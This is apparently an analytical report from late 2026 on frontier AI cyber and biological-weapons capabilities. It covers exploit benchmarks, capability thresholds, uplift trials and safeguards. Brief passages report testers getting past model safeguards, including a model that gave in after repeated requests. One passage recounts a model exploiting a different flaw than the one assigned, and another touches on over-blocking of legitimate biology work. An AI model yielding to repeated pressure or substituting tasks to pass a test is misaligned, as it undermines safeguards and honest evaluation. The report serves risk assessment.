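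Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models for cyber capabilities, got a very different result. GPT-5 solved 29 of its 41 challenges, and the newer model solved only 26. Irregular had not made full use of the newer model's ability to keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, while OpenAI's own tests allowed up to ten windows. Much of the jump from 27% to 76% may therefore reflect the ability to keep working on long tasks more than new skill. That ability is still useful to an attacker. On OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5 failed all four of the scenarios for which OpenAI lists a result, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all.

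OpenAI did not rate that model "High" for cybersecurity, because it still made too many mistakes to run attacks consistently. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Under OpenAI's definition, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

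GPT-5.3-Codex was no better than its predecessor at capture-the-flag challenges, and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). It improved clearly on the cyber range, passing 80% of 15 scenarios, up from 53%. A pass required one success in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks had no defenders who might have noticed the failed attempts. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the model had High capability, but was not certain that it did.

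### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the general-purpose model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic said that over a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

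No public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview at the time. Two suitable ones appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes the results. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. Models earn partial credit for 16 milestones, the highest of which is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached this milestone on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model reached it on any of them in the standard setup.

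ExploitGym is a broader test, with 898 repaired flaws in open-source programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The testers had switched off some of the protections that real systems use, so the total overstates what the model could do against a well-maintained computer. Both models had this advantage, however, so it does not easily explain the tenfold difference between them.

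Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency under fixed rules. In simulation, Mythos Preview could steal $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amount Anthropic's models could steal had been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. That rate is a poor basis for forecasting, because it would mean growth of more than 100,000-fold in a year, one valuable contract can change the total a lot, and Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12.

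By June, rival models scored about the same on some tests. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* lists CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI's model for authorized security work), 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. These scores are too close to show much about which model is more dangerous. The gap between OpenAI's two models was wider on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored about 26%.

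### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's highest cyber rating is "Critical". A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them, in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. (A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack.)
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

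On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's first Critical model came about seven months after its first High one.

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The descriptions and counts come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and most of the percentages come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's scores. Irregular ran the last two tests.

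| Test | What it contained | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 20 V8 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, in an updated version | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | discovery of 183 confirmed flaws in browser software | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | analysis of 262 programs without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
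| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, almost all with zero-days | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The perfect score in the first row probably overstates Astra's ability. OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included some of the old flaws, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built the second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39%, and Sol's fell even more steeply.

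Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder and the scoring may differ. The older test gives partial credit and counts the best results from five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution. But the newer test is the better guide to progress, and Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on it. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

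OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the kernel of an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and they supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

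This is strong evidence that a model can do expert work unaided, but weaker evidence that it can do so against "many" hardened systems. In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target and solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI may have succeeded where Irregular didn't because it allowed more time and more agents, or because the targets differed. The Critical rating brought stricter obligations and a delay, so OpenAI had a reason not to apply it lightly, although reporting a dramatic capability also helps advertise the model.

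OpenAI measured Astra's capabilities with the wider access it gives approved defenders, so ordinary customers get less capability than it measured. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming equal prices per unit of text. For an attacker choosing among many targets, the lower cost may matter as much as the higher scores.

### Independent estimates of the growth rate

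Labs keep replacing their tests as models become too capable for them, so their scores can't be combined into a growth rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to estimate one. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

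AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI compares its estimates with METR's for general software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes similar work by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison.

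| Estimate | Time horizon doubles every | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Three groups using different tasks estimate recent doubling times of between four and six months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin. AISI cannot measure that margin because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

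The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to grow. However, the 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

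AISI's "The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network and nobody is defending it, so the results apply best to the many small, poorly protected organizations.

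### How soon others catch up

Rivals have caught up quickly, so one careful lab can't decide alone who gets to use these capabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI dates both models to April 2026.

Open-weight models are further behind, but the gap has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made a similar estimate. It judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released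 four months earlier.

These models are also cheap to run. AISI calculates that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards barely hindered AISI. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but agreed after AISI repeated the request a few times.

By the summer, however, the open-weight models had not matched the jump of April 2026. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the most capable models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards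 did not block the attempts. Four publicly released closed models had completed the same range by then.

With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against using the lag to make this kind of prediction, because it is unclear whether open-weight developers can repeat such a large jump. But even a lag of a year would give defenders little time, since many organizations take several years to replace their computer systems.

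### What has changed in actual attacks

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" from September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

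According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many. A single attack on a shared supplier could also produce reports from many of its customers.

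The NCSC said that the attacks it saw were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. These attacks were far less advanced than what Astra did in OpenAI's laboratory. An example of a novel attack would be a criminal group without experts using a model to find zero-days in well-protected systems and break into them one after another. The tests suggest that such attacks are becoming technically possible, but neither the NCSC's account nor the Japanese figures show that they have begun.

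Cheaper versions of old attacks can still do a lot of damage. Suppose an intrusion attempt costs a criminal $100 in labor, succeeds once in 200 tries and yields $10,000 when it succeeds. The expected return is $50, half the cost, so the attempt isn't worth making. If an AI agent lowers the cost to $5, the same attempt becomes profitable without any improvement in skill. Small businesses, clinics and town councils that were never worth an expert's time then become targets.

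The autumn attacks only partly support the argument about racing. The NCSC's description points to cheap open models and stolen access rather than the newest model from a leading lab. As section 2 noted, an attacker can choose any model that is good enough and poorly protected. Slower releases by Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn would probably have done little to prevent these attacks. Over a longer period, the leading labs' pace matters more, because their capabilities have tended to reach open-weight models within months.

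### Why the balance depends on patches

Software makers can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and labs have tried to give them a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies and open-source developers early use of Mythos Preview to secure important software. OpenAI first let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and planned to give more defenders access through its Daybreak program. OpenAI also had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws the model had found in the browser and operating system, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

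AI can also help prevent flaws. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, such as never making a certain kind of memory error. This used to be laborious. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. The proofs cover only the properties someone chose to state, and in one case they rule out memory errors only for inputs up to a set size. Most existing software has no such proofs, and its safety will depend on repairs for the near future.

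A repair, or patch, protects users only after they install it. Before that, the maker has to confirm the flaw, write the patch, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it. Publishing the patch also reveals to attackers that older copies are vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that attackers now lose much less time than they used to in turning a newly found bug into a working exploit. ExploitBench's tasks give the model a flaw that has already been repaired, so a high score means that unpatched systems are in danger soon after a patch comes out.

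Suppose attackers need 20 days to build an exploit after a patch appears, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. If the hospital then cuts its own time to three days, the exposure falls to two days.

AI may therefore make some organizations safer and others less safe. Browsers usually update themselves within days, so their users may become safer as makers find and repair more flaws. A factory that can't stop its machines for an update, or a clinic whose equipment no longer receives updates, benefits little when AI helps to repair thousands of flaws, and attackers can exploit those flaws sooner. Finding more flaws could even reduce security for a while if the volunteers who maintain open-source software receive more reports than they can handle.

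Organizations that cannot patch quickly can still separate important machines from the rest of the network and watch for unusual activity. Current models seem weaker against such monitoring. In Irregular's smaller challenges, Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection.

Competition between labs affects cybersecurity most directly by shortening defenders' head start. A lab can restrict access to a model while software makers repair the flaws it finds, but that head start lasts only until someone else offers a similar model more widely. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Software makers can find and repair many flaws in that time, but users who are slow to update may still be running the old versions by then.

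## What is known about AI and biological weapons

By 2025, frontier models answered laboratory questions better than most specialists. It is much less clear whether that makes a biological attack more likely. Nobody can test a real attack, and the largest public trial of a harmless substitute used models now more than a year old. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore had to choose their safeguards without knowing how dangerous their models are.

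### The stages of an attack

A biological attack has four broad stages: planning, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the agent in a laboratory, and releasing it. Attackers have to complete all four, so a model's help with one stage matters most if that stage was what held them back.

If a group has an independent 50% chance of getting through each of four stages, one of which is planning, its overall chance of success is about 6%. A model that made its planning perfect would raise this to 12.5%, the most that better planning alone could achieve. But if the group had only a 5% chance of planning the attack properly, the same model would multiply its overall chance of success by 20.

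| Stage | What it mainly requires | Public tests of AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge and judgment | Question-and-answer tests, graded written plans |
| Acquisition | Money and access to regulated materials | Written plans only |
| Laboratory work | Hands-on skill, and recognizing what went wrong | Troubleshooting questions, a few trials in real laboratories |
| Release | Practical skill outside the laboratory | Almost none |

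Question-and-answer tests cover planning fairly well but laboratory work only in part. They can show whether a model knows why an experiment failed, but not whether a beginner could fix it with the model's help.

### Tests on paper

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images.

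Strict scoring explains part of that low figure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) describes a format in which the test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question right only about a quarter of the time. Even so, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties.

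AISI found a similar pattern with its own questions. By late 2025, every frontier model it tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, and the best model scored almost 1.9 times the experts' 44%. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) as those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the model group succeeded.

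Zhang and colleagues compared 57 novices, with and without AI, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those who could use several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as possible. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

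The result is large, but only ten participants took the written and multiple-choice tests. They alternated between working with and without AI, and everyone knew when they had it. A few participants also found questions from two of the tests online.

Research is messier than such tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results, and introduces 100 tasks based on raw data. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turns records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories into 20 tasks. In each task, a model receives the information the researchers had at some point and has to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence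 hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The grading treats the laboratory's own decision as correct, so it may penalize some sensible alternatives.

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The labs' own trials

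Some AI labs have directly measured uplift, meaning how much a model helps people do a task. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

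With groups this small, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. A written plan also covers only the early stages of an attack, and graders may give a high score to a plan that reads well but would fail in practice.

Anthropic later ran trials with experts, who can recognize bad advice and ask better questions. In November 2025, it tested PhD-level biologists on a virology task, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of 33 such experts, the average scores were 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Both trials were done on paper, so they don't show how much a model helps an expert in the laboratory.

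### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

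Participants worked on harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedures and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Success in the main comparison meant completing three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
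|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Later estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no benefit from AI, but its interval is very wide. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and the interval is consistent with a rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The difference in cell growing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The last row combines all the tasks, and Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped at 85.5%. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

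So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It can't distinguish no help from moderate help. Experts and practiced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were far lower, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters' clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the tasks would be for both groups.

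Hong and colleagues made the participants' job easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and never asking anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But participants could work only during the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

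Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that beginners' lack of manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, only partly explains the weak result. They and a colleague, working for the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks.

The original analysis found that 56 people in that group had made the right choice at an early step, which they carried out entirely on a computer. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the laboratory work. But the notebooks show that only 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice. Among those 29, the success rate in the laboratory was 41%, compared with 21% among all 56.

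Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial might show more uplift. However, the 29 people who got the early step right may have been more skilled than the rest, so 41% is probably too optimistic for the whole group. Better answers to old questions also don't guarantee that beginners would act on them correctly.

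*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), another SecureBio article, disputes how much protection inexperience provides. It estimates that, among skills learned by doing, basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for its security.

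The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks.

### Old models and new evidence

The trial reassured some experts, and according to METR, whose researcher helped run it, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. This was reasonable, because models that beat virologists on written tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Critics reply that by the time a trial finishes, newer models have replaced the ones it tested, as happened with this trial.

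| Event | Date | Days since the first session |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory session | June 26, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 becomes available to participants | August 7, 2025 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 becomes available to participants | August 18, 2025 | 53 |
| Last session | August 22, 2025 | 57 |
| Hong and colleagues' paper appears | February 18, 2026 | 237 |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 285 |

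METR counted four frontier model launches during the eight weeks of sessions. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it announced Mythos Preview 48 days later. By early December 2026, the trial's newest results were more than 15 months old, and no trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

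The laboratory work took up the first 57 of the 237 days between its start and publication. The other 180 days came after it ended, so faster analysis could shorten the delay a lot. But even if the results had come out a month after the last session, an AI company waiting for them would have held back its model for about three months. METR says companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

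Preparing the trial took four people more than a year, which adds to the delay, though a second trial should be quicker to set up. METR sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. This trial cost $1.9 million, about what Anthropic took in every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

It proposes trials about every six months, alongside the faster tests that labs run for each release. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, the lab could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This approach would not work for open-weight models, but it would let labs keep releasing other models while better evidence came in, provided the risk in the meantime was tolerable.

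Because of its age, the trial can't show whether today's models are safe or dangerous, but future researchers can use it as a baseline. If 20% of beginners with a new model completed the same three tasks, that result would be hard to dismiss.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the users in Anthropic's September report on possible bioweapons research were scientists, and Anthropic blocked them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. The cases show that people with scientific training use frontier models for sensitive work, but they do not prove that anyone meant to build a weapon, since legitimate research can look the same. The 153-person trial did not measure how much people with that training gain from the models.

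### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter for biology include biological design tools, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures and propose new ones. These tools could help experts create new biological weapons, whereas the concern about chatbots has mostly been that they help less skilled people reproduce known ones.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The study did not show that AI can design a virus that infects people, which would be a different and probably much harder problem. The researchers also had the laboratory and expertise to build and test hundreds of designs.

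MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes a similar demonstration in chemistry, in which a drug-discovery AI system generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, and the article notes that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

Biological design tools used to require specialist training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general-purpose models that write and run software are removing that requirement. These models can operate the tools for beginners and let experts test far more designs. They could also make it easier to remove a tool's safeguards. If GovAI is right, a lab that improves its model's programming ability also makes other groups' biological tools more useful, and evaluating the model by itself would not reveal this.

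### Acting without proof

Labs could once argue that their models were safe because a model that knew less biology than an expert was unlikely to replace one. That argument stopped working once models outscored experts on written tests, but nothing showed that the models were dangerous either.

Anthropic's safety framework called for protections known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those protections in May 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). That summer, OpenAI used the same reasoning when it gave ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking precautionary High ratings for biology.

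Such caution makes sense because a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one annoys researchers and loses some sales. But the approach depends on safeguards that work, and AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Doing so did become harder for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes with one model, but more than seven hours and a new method of attack with another released six months later.

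Stronger filters also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar sensitive work such as virology and toxicology. Commercial pressure could explain the change, because blocked customers can go elsewhere, but it could equally have been a sensible correction. Determining which would require measuring how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change, as well as the number of blocks.

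### Judgments on the newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a recent change to the threshold for novel weapons.

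| Model | Lab's judgment |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reaches CB-1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reaches CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Does not reach CB-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity; biology not mentioned in the safety overview |

Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 led it to strengthen protections in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic was also uncertain about Mythos 5.1, but it judged the model to be below CB-2 and released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards, remains restricted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access.

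OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists seven main points, none of which concerns biology. OpenAI was already treating much weaker models as High for biological risk in 2025, so the omission is not evidence that Astra's risk is low. But readers of the overview have less information about this risk than Anthropic's customers do.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for those models, quotes results from an exercise with experts in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on several scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These results are estimates and opinions, and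 a comparison with a control group would have been stronger evidence. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have met it. He also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability, because each model does a little better than the last until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses.

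The LabBench results make that worry more concrete. If a one-sentence hint can bring out knowledge a model already has, a modest improvement in the model's judgment, or a better tool built around it, could quickly make it much more useful. Experts could supply such hints themselves, which is one more reason to test models in a real laboratory with experts as well as beginners.

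## Why testing lags behind the models being tested

Laboratory trials with people inherently take months. Most dangerous-capability evaluations run on computers and take hours or days, but they have also fallen behind the models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published a week after the Hugging Face breach, reports that testers complain of benchmarks that are too easy, harder ones that cost too much, restricted access and, in some cases, far less time than before. Rivalry between labs causes only some of these problems, and an agreement to slow down would not solve the others.

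### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to 100%. It is then no longer informative, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one get almost the same score. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. A saturated score can therefore hide a jump in ability, or overstate ability if the model has memorized the answers.

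Tests would saturate even if only one lab were building models, but they saturate more often when development is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Suppose a test takes six months to build and would have stayed useful for a year at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would stay useful for only six months, so its builders would have to start on a replacement the day they published it.

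Test builders also have to guess how good models will be when the test is ready, and most forecasts of AI progress have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

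Todd's own forecasts underestimated AI progress. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. These predictions were more optimistic than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

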